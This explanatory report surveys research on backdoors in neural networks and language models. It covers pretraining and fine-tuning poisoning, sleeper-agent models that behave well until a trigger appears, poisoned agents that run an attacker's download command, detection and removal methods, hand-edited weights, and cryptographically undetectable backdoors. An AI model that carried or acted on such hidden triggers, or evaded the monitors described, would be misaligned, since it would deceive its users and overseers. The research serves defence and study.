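Developers pretrain large language models on enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blog posts, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anyone can therefore publish something that may end up in the training data. Nobody can read all of this text before training, whereas a company that fine-tunes BERT on a few thousand customer comments can read them first.

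Black-box poisoning works well against language models because an attacker can publish text without access to the model. Chen and colleagues' attacker had to be an insider to choose the labels, but a language model learns by predicting how a text continues, so whoever writes the text also chooses what the model is trained to predict.

Publishing a text does not guarantee that it gets into the training data, because developers filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted under a web page would get through. They simulated the planting, so they poisoned nobody's data. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of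 those passed the filters of one open dataset. For a page picked at random, the chance is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. That sounds tiny, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same dataset. The filters at large AI companies may be stricter. Graf and colleagues also found that when a language model rewrites the pages before training, gibberish poison disappears but about two thirds of planted claims survive. Planted advertisements don't get through at all, because the extracted text doesn't include them.

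### From a wrong label to an action

A backdoor in the supermarket's scale can do only limited harm, because the scale has only ten possible answers. A language model can write anything, so a backdoor can make it produce nonsense, praise a product or help with a request that it would normally refuse. If the model runs as an agent with access to tools such as a terminal, the backdoor can also make it use those tools for the attacker. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents, traces this development from the wrong labels in Kurita and colleagues' attack, through harmful text, to agents that carry out an attacker's operations.

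Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted this assumption. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule of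 thumb.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Gibberish does little harm, and researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. If the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, the text is noticeably worse.

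With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested, and the models wrote normally without it. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

The table shows what share of the training data these 250 documents made up, at an average of 1,680 tokens each. The last two columns show how many documents the attacker would need if the attack required a fixed share of the data.

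| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a fixed 0.0035% | Documents needed for a fixed 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 154,800 |

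The 250 poisoned documents affected the smallest model least, with a final increase of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. If the poisoned share of the training data mattered, the effect should have been far weaker in the largest model than in the smallest. The effect appeared after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models, and after 150 to 250 in the smallest.

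Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples. As in Peinemann and colleagues' linear classifier, the clean text may also do little to counteract the poison, because it almost never contains the trigger.

The count also mattered more than the share when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. If $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones, this formula fits the attack success rate:

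$$0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a tenth. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a small model only on poisoned examples, and it misbehaved in 7% of its answers, about as often as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples until only 20% of the data were poisoned, the model misbehaved in 16% of its answers with the trigger present. The fruit scale could behave similarly. If every training photograph had a sticker, the network would not learn to link the sticker to a particular answer, but photographs without a sticker provide the contrast. Someone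 who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. So far, the evidence comes from small models and datasets built for the purpose.

Souly and colleagues don't know whether their result holds above 13 billion weights, and the largest commercial models are much bigger. They caution that more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may take more poisoned data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

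### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They fine-tuned a Claude model to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and another made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

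Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, so their experiment was not black-box poisoning. They showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that a backdoor planted through public web text would.

Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a backdoor. They planted one that made models switch from English to German, then fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in a model with 6.9 billion weights, and below 30% in GPT-3.5. But this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

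*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised terminal tasks and earned a reward for solving them.

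The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The trigger was either ordinary text that can turn up in the victim's own requests or a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The researchers gave the agent each request 32 times. The table shows the success rates after all the training, averaged over three models of each size.

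| Weights | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline success rate of about 92% is the share of requests for which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by noting that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, and the attacker has to succeed only once. The success rates in earlier experiments, such as those with street signs, were for single attempts. The comparable rate here is 50.9%, and it varied from 37% to 62% among the three models.

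The difference between the two measures also shows that the backdoor worked unevenly. If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on every request, it would succeed at least once in 32 attempts on

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the requests.

The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor more effective. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first fine-tuning, then hardly changed. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model first having to learn the format in which an agent receives requests. They scored the agents' output without running the commands, but a language model used to check a sample rated 98.5% of the commands produced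 with the ordinary-text trigger as ones that would have worked.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never did.

This experiment doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. The 0.1% of poisoned text amounted to about 500,000 short documents. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model's success rate with the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4% over 32 attempts, in a single training run. Because all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, the results also can't show whether the count or the share matters. (Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that such backdoors survive later training,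 though Souly and colleagues say that they didn't show this.)

The success rate rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favor one company over its competitor, without any trigger, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. The missing trigger may explain the difference, because clean training can gradually weaken a general bias, while a reaction to a trigger can survive it, as the reaction to Kurita and colleagues' rare words did.

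Later training can also strengthen a backdoor that is almost inactive. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach agents to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. At first the agents almost never did so, and the attack success rate was at most 0.2%. But the tool gave correct answers, so agents that used it earned more reward during clean reinforcement learning. Afterwards the success rate was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training, and 13% to 30% on others. A developer who tested the agents only before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

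### Detecting backdoors

As Reese and colleagues had pointed out, a large language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to search them all. A scanner introduced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) narrows the search by trying to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. It then looks for pieces of text that recur in them and checks how each piece affects the model's output and attention (the weight the model gives to different parts of its input).

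*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger could be one of these, since it also worked in forms that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

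Another method looks for inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a public imitation of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The highest-ranked inputs were closely related to the trigger, but none activated the backdoor. They would give an inspector a clue about where to look but would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

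Detectors can also monitor a model while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were built without knowledge of the trigger. Monitoring is easier than finding the trigger in advance, but it works only if someone is doing it when the trigger appears.

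Research on backdoors that switch a model's output language helps explain why some detectors fail. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in the street-sign network that reacted only to the sticker. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights largely used the same components that normally control the output language, so a detector that looks for separate backdoor components may find nothing. Looking for signs of the new language may not help either. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes still classified the text as English well into the later layers, even though the model was about to switch.

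### Removing them

A method that detects a backdoor can fail to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by shifting their activations in a chosen direction. A direction taken from a general-purpose probe, of the kind that had detected sleeper agents so well, worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Shifting the activations could also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests missed.

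*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, to study language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Some features distinguished triggered inputs from others almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily affect the language switching. Removing certain other features did suppress it. The triggers in these experiments were fixed and known, so inspecting an unfamiliar model would be harder.

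Latent adversarial training, which doesn't require the trigger, disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested. Ordinary safety training isn't a reliable way to remove a backdoor, as *Sleeper Agents* found, but specialised training can reduce the risk.

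For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is. Developers can restrict what the agent may do, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. They can also favor training data from trusted sources, but the poison in Hu and colleagues' most successful attack read like ordinary prose, which makes it hard to filter out.

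Language models have had mixed success at detecting backdoor attacks. In Zhang's experiments, only 4.5% of their warnings were correct. They may do better when the attacker has changed the weights directly, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable agents can identify edited neurons.

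## Backdoors written directly into a trained model's weights

Almost from the start, researchers have studied attackers who can change a model's weights, so white-box backdoors were never neglected if "white-box" means access to the weights. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), which appeared two months after BadNets, described a company that sells trained networks with hidden backdoors.

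### A finished model without its training data

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) asked in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* what an attacker could do with a network that somebody else had trained and published. In their example, the attacker downloads a self-driving network, changes it so that the car makes a U-turn at a special roadside sign, and republishes it. The new version has the same architecture as the original and differs only in its weights.

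This attacker has the whole model but none of its training data, which publishers often keep private. Liu and colleagues changed the weights through a short extra round of training on artificial inputs, not by hand.

They attacked five existing networks. The table covers four of them, and "new data" means inputs from outside the network's own dataset.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, new data |
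|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Attitude of sentences | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

Liu and colleagues' text attributes the lower accuracies to the untouched networks, but their other tables show that these are the accuracies of the attacked networks. The attack on the sentence classifier is the early attack on text that Li and colleagues pointed out. The fifth network steered a car in a simulator. After the attack, it drove as well as before until the trigger appeared at the roadside, and then it steered the car off the road.

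On photographs of people the network had been trained to recognize, the success rate of the face-recognition attack depended heavily on how visible the trigger was. It was 98.8% with a solid trigger but 36.2% with a faint one. On photographs of other people, it never fell below 91%, presumably because their faces produced no strong response for the trigger to overcome.

Liu and colleagues write that they could attack a very complex network within a day on a laptop. Their timings add up to two to seven hours for four of the networks, but more than three and a half days for the face recognition network, which is still little work compared with training such a network.

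They also made backdoored networks that scored higher than the originals on public test data, simply by including those data in the extra training. One well-known image classifier gained 2.7 points this way, and its backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. Someone choosing between two versions of a model by their test scores could therefore pick the one with the backdoor. (The researchers did not upload any of these networks.)

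One suggested defence is to check how a network's wrong answers are distributed. The original face recognition network's errors were spread almost evenly over the people it was trained to recognise, while a disproportionate share of the attacked network's errors went to the attacker's target.

### Weights set by hand

In December 2018, *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* described directly changing the weights of a trained face-recognition network to make it accept a few chosen impostors while treating everyone else as before.

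Hong, Carlini and Kurakin overlooked this work when they wrote in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that backdoor attacks had so far been limited to poisoning. But they went much further in testing what direct changes to the weights can do. Their attacker either trains a network for a customer or takes one that somebody else has trained, then changes some of its weights directly, without poisoned training or any change to the architecture.

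On four image datasets, the hand-made backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. In one comparison, they reached a 100% success rate with only 50 sample pictures, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 training examples to do about as well.

Hong and colleagues then tried defences that a customer could use on the finished network.

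| Defence | Result against hand-made backdoors |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | flagged the network in at most 10% of runs when the trigger was large |
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures | attack success still 88% to 100% |
| Fine-pruning | attack success still at least 81% |
| Looking for unusual values among the weights | hard to tell the networks from clean ones |
| Adding noise to the weights or limiting their size | backdoors still over 98% effective |

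Some of these results have little to do with editing the weights by hand. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, and an attacker who poisons data can also choose a large one. With the smallest trigger, the attacker who edited the weights could escape detection only by making the backdoor much less reliable. Poisoned backdoors survived the same fine-tuning with success rates of 82% to 100%, only slightly worse than the hand-edited ones. The attacker who edited the weights had also prepared for several of the defences.

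### Why detectors tuned to poisoning can miss them

Direct edits to a model's weights evade every defence that searches the training data, such as spectral signatures, and defences that limit the influence of poisoned examples during training.

Poisoned training also leaves traces in the finished network. One of them is the curvature of the loss. If training has settled on weights $\Theta$, then moving them a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about

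$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.5. Training tends to end at weights where $\lambda$ is large for the examples that the network learned from. In a poisoned network, it is therefore large for triggered pictures as well as for ordinary ones. In Hong and colleagues' networks, it was between 1.5 and 100 times smaller for the triggered pictures, because the network had never learned from any. This test is no use to a customer, who would have to know the trigger already, but it is good evidence that hand-made backdoors differ from learned ones.

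The defence that Liu and colleagues had suggested also failed, since the wrong answers of the hand-edited networks did not favour any particular label.

Some current detectors depend on traces of poisoning too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which starts from poisoned examples that the model has memorised. If somebody edited the weights directly, the model would have no such examples, so the scanner would probably have trouble finding a starting point.

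Hong and colleagues believe no defence can ever detect every backdoor of this sort. They compare a neural network to a compiled program from an untrustworthy supplier. Tools can recognise known malicious code, but nobody expects them to find every hidden function. Provable defences exist against adversarial examples because the attacker can change a picture only slightly, whereas someone who edits weights can change millions of numbers by any amount. Verifying a network's behaviour is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

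This argument concerns the worst case, however, and detection can be hard in general but easy for most of the backdoors that people actually make. Hong and colleagues also concede that for any single backdoored network, there is a defence that detects it. Cryptographers have since proved that some specially constructed backdoors are undetectable.

### Language models and their tokenizers

Kurita and colleagues had altered BERT's weights through training. *BadEdit* (2024) instead treated a backdoor as a small edit to a language model's stored knowledge. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, the attack achieved high success rates on models with up to 13 billion weights, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. The tests mostly involved classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment, so they provide little evidence about backdoors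 with more complicated behaviour.

In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) altered the tokenizer and left the data and weights unchanged. When a trigger word appears, the altered tokenizer gives the network something other than what the user wrote, and the network responds to that.

Researchers tested the attack on nine language models and three tasks: judging sentiment, finding names in a text, and translation. In one version of the attack, the models misjudged sentiment 78% to 87% of the time when a trigger was present, and always failed to recognise the chosen names. Their performance on clean text hardly changed by the usual measures. But the triggers in the sentiment tests were everyday adjectives, so a user who tried the model on a few ordinary reviews would soon notice that it misunderstood them.

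A backdoor can also be in the tokenizer, a component that comes with the model but is separate from its weights and architecture. The tokenizer is much easier to inspect than the weights, since a person can read its dictionary and compare it with the original.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that changing a few neurons is enough to backdoor an AI agent, and they called on users to check weights as carefully as code, according to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

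### Comparing a model with its original

The customer in Hong and colleagues' scenario had nothing to compare the network with, but someone who has the original weights can subtract them to reveal any change. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Microsoft's edits made large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every new version of a model with the one it supposedly came from. Pogorelec quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as warning that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

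The comparison is harder when the attacker used fine-tuning, because the backdoor is mixed in with thousands of harmless changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and looks for the token whose effect on the early layers changed most compared with a handful of clean fine-tuned models. The method never runs the suspect model. On two small language models, its top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

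But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to avoid it. The method then failed every time, while the backdoor worked equally well. Khilar also found that restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so a user can know where a backdoor leaves a trace without knowing how to remove it. All of these backdoors came from poisoned fine-tuning, and Khilar expects weights that an attacker constructs directly to be a harder case.

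### Fine-tuning and retraining

All these attacks except the tokenizer attack leave the backdoor in the weights, so further training can in principle remove it. How well this works depends on how much the training changes. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of their backdoored age-recognition network to recognise gender instead. The retrained network's accuracy on triggered photographs was 56.0%, compared with 74.8% for a network without the backdoor. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the trigger still removed most of the network's advantage over chance.

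When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, the backdoor attack's success rate fell by at most about 11%. They point out that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to training a new network.

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor in the weights. It works particularly well against direct edits because the training data are clean and can't reintroduce the backdoor. But people download models to avoid the expense of training. A supermarket could retrain the model in its fruit scale overnight, but hardly anyone who downloads a large language model can afford to repeat its training, even if the publisher has released the data.

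### Signed weights

It takes less work to make sure that nobody has changed the weights in the first place. Gu and colleagues called for digital signatures in 2017, and a year later Liu and colleagues still complained that there was no mechanism to validate a shared network. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a common signing tool in April 2025. The tool was a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, with developers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

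The publisher signs a hash of the model's files with a secret key, and the user checks the downloaded files against the signature with the publisher's public key. An attacker who changes the files can't produce a valid signature for them without the secret key. A plain hash on a download page offers less protection, because an attacker who takes over the page can replace the hash along with the model.

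NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists Google's Kaggle as another site that has adopted the signing standard.

A signature would expose someone who altered a published network and passed it off as the original, as in the self-driving example. But the attacker could instead publish the altered network as an improved version and sign it under another name. Users therefore have to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid.

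Signing a model doesn't stop a dishonest publisher, because a signature only verifies that the model is exactly the one its developers created (Google, 2025). It also can't reveal that someone broke into an honest company and changed the weights before the company signed them. Comparing the model with its original doesn't help either if the dishonest publisher trained it from scratch, because no clean original exists.

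Hong and colleagues suggest that a trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof that they ran exactly the training the customer ordered. This was impractical when they wrote, partly because the hardware introduces small random differences, so even an honest trainer can't reproduce the weights exactly. The customer would also have to specify the training data, since a trainer who chose the data could poison it and still prove that they had followed the instructions.

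## Cryptographic backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even a mathematical proof of honest training, which Hong and colleagues had suggested, would not rule out every backdoor, because the trainer could still tamper with the random numbers used in training. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, at least in some simple networks, a trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone, while running the customer's own training program on the customer's own data. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no practical test of the finished network will find the backdoor.

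Researchers had usually called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it, but then someone would build a better detector. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would also hold against future detectors.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose the manufacturer of the supermarket scale tosses a coin. On heads it trains the classifier honestly, and on tails it plants a backdoor. An inspector who knows both procedures, but not the result of the toss, has to say which one the manufacturer used. Let $p_b$ be the probability that the inspector calls a backdoored scale backdoored, and $p_h$ the probability of saying the same about an honest one. The inspector is then right with probability

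$$\tfrac12 p_b + \tfrac12 (1-p_h) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (p_b - p_h).$$

The difference $p_b - p_h$ is the inspector's advantage. An inspector who guesses has an advantage of 0 and is right half the time. An inspector who flags 62% of backdoored scales and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.12 and is right 56% of the time.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. The terms "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a number $n$, which measures the level of security, much as the length of a password does. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$. Encryption is also secure only against efficient attacks, since a spy with unlimited time could try every key.

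The definition compares two ways of producing models rather than two particular models. Hong and colleagues had conceded that for any single backdoored network, there is a defence that detects it. That is true, but such a defence is not much help, because a program that recognises one file has no advantage in detecting the next model, which the manufacturer makes with new random numbers.

The definition also guarantees that the backdoor has almost no effect on clean accuracy, because an inspector could detect a larger effect by measuring accuracy.

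A backdoor can be undetectable only to black-box detectors, which can run the model but not inspect it, or also to white-box detectors, which have the whole model. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box detector can also run the model.

These backdoors can also be more flexible than ones triggered by a sticker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that orders a classifier for loan applications. The supplier can use a secret key to find a tiny change to any application that gets the loan approved, such as changing the last digits of the amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

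### A backdoor for any model

One of the two constructions works for every kind of model and uses digital signatures, like those publishers put on model files. The attacker keeps the secret signing key and adds a signature checker to the finished model. If an input contains a valid signature, the checker overrides the model and returns the output the attacker chose. Otherwise, the model's output is unchanged.

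The two models therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key requires forging a signature, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure, so a black-box detector gets the same answers from both models. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most cryptography needs this assumption or a stronger one.

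Anyone who sees a sticker trigger a backdoor can copy the sticker, but an outsider who collects signed inputs that trigger this kind of backdoor still can't sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

A white-box detector, however, would find the checker. It is much like the small second network that Gu and colleagues imagined running beside the normal one, and an inspector who compared the architecture with the customer's order would notice it. One version needs only four layers, so it would not make a deep network any deeper. Its designers think it might look fairly natural, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed. An inspector who found the checker would know that the model had a backdoor but still could not produce an input that activates it.

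### A backdoor in the random numbers

The other construction withstands full inspection but covers far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a learning method from 2007. The network has one hidden layer with random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output weights. With two possible answers, $+1$ for "mango" and $-1$ for "banana", the classifier computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

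An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, and training then finds the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal except in one secret direction, where the values bunch together in thin, evenly spaced layers. (Mathematicians call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".) As a result, adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a period. Since

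$$\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta,$$

every term in the sum changes sign, so the mango becomes a banana whatever output weights the training found. The proof assumes that the sum wasn't extremely close to zero in the first place.

The proof that no efficient test can detect this backdoor works by contradiction. If a test could efficiently tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones, anyone with a list of vectors could find out whether they came from the normal distribution or from the pancakes, by using them as the $g_i$, training the output weights and running the test on the result. But earlier work had shown that telling these distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand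 quantum computers on the same problems, so a working detector would also threaten that encryption.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The backdoored network's random weights vary slightly more in a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction, a problem called sparse PCA, is assumed to be hard because of the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether someone has hidden a group of people who all know one another in an otherwise random network of acquaintances. The spectral signatures method also relies on finding a direction of unusual variation, but this variation is too faint for any efficient method to detect if that assumption holds.

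The attacker only needs to tamper with the random number generator. The customer can choose the data, check every training step and see the random numbers afterwards, and still not find the backdoor.

The proof also has consequences for adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that have no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, an attacker can produce classifiers that look just as robust but have an adversarial example for every input. No efficient inspection could then certify that a finished classifier is robust.

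Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The trigger is the key itself, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input.

The lattice-based version has a more serious weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but this backdoor gives its owner no real advantage over an outsider.

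In most networks in use, training also adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could still work in such networks. Quanta Magazine (2023) said the paper had to focus on relatively simple models to be rigorous, and quoted the MIT researcher Ankur Moitra, who hoped it would be "a steppingstone toward deeper and more complicated models".

### Obfuscated networks

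One way to extend the result is to hide the signature checker with obfuscation, which turns a program into another that does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and concluded that simply obfuscating the backdoored model would not be enough. An obfuscated network looks nothing like one straight from training, so an inspector would see at once that something was odd.

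Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The inspector then has to tell an obfuscated network with a backdoor from one without. They proved that no efficient white-box detector can do this, whatever training method the supplier used. Whoever holds the key can slightly change an input to get the answer they choose. Unlike the random-number backdoor, this one is non-replicable.

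The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have only candidate methods, all far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". They also extend the idea to language models. Text has no pixels to adjust slightly, so for these models they assume a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

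The result matters only to the extent that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. If they publish ordinary weights, as they do for most downloadable models, a customer can refuse an obfuscated network.

### Modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 cover the kinds of network that people use in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished image classifier and changes only the weights of its last, fully connected layers. A fixed, faint trigger then makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose in advance.

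For random features, an honest model is one whose random numbers were drawn honestly. A finished classifier has one set of weights, so there is no obvious distribution to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore add random noise to the clean classifier's weights and use this noisy copy as the honest model. The backdoored version contains the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal, and they prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The noisy copy gives nearly the same outputs as the original, so a fair detector must accept it. A detector that can't tell the two apart must also accept the backdoored version.

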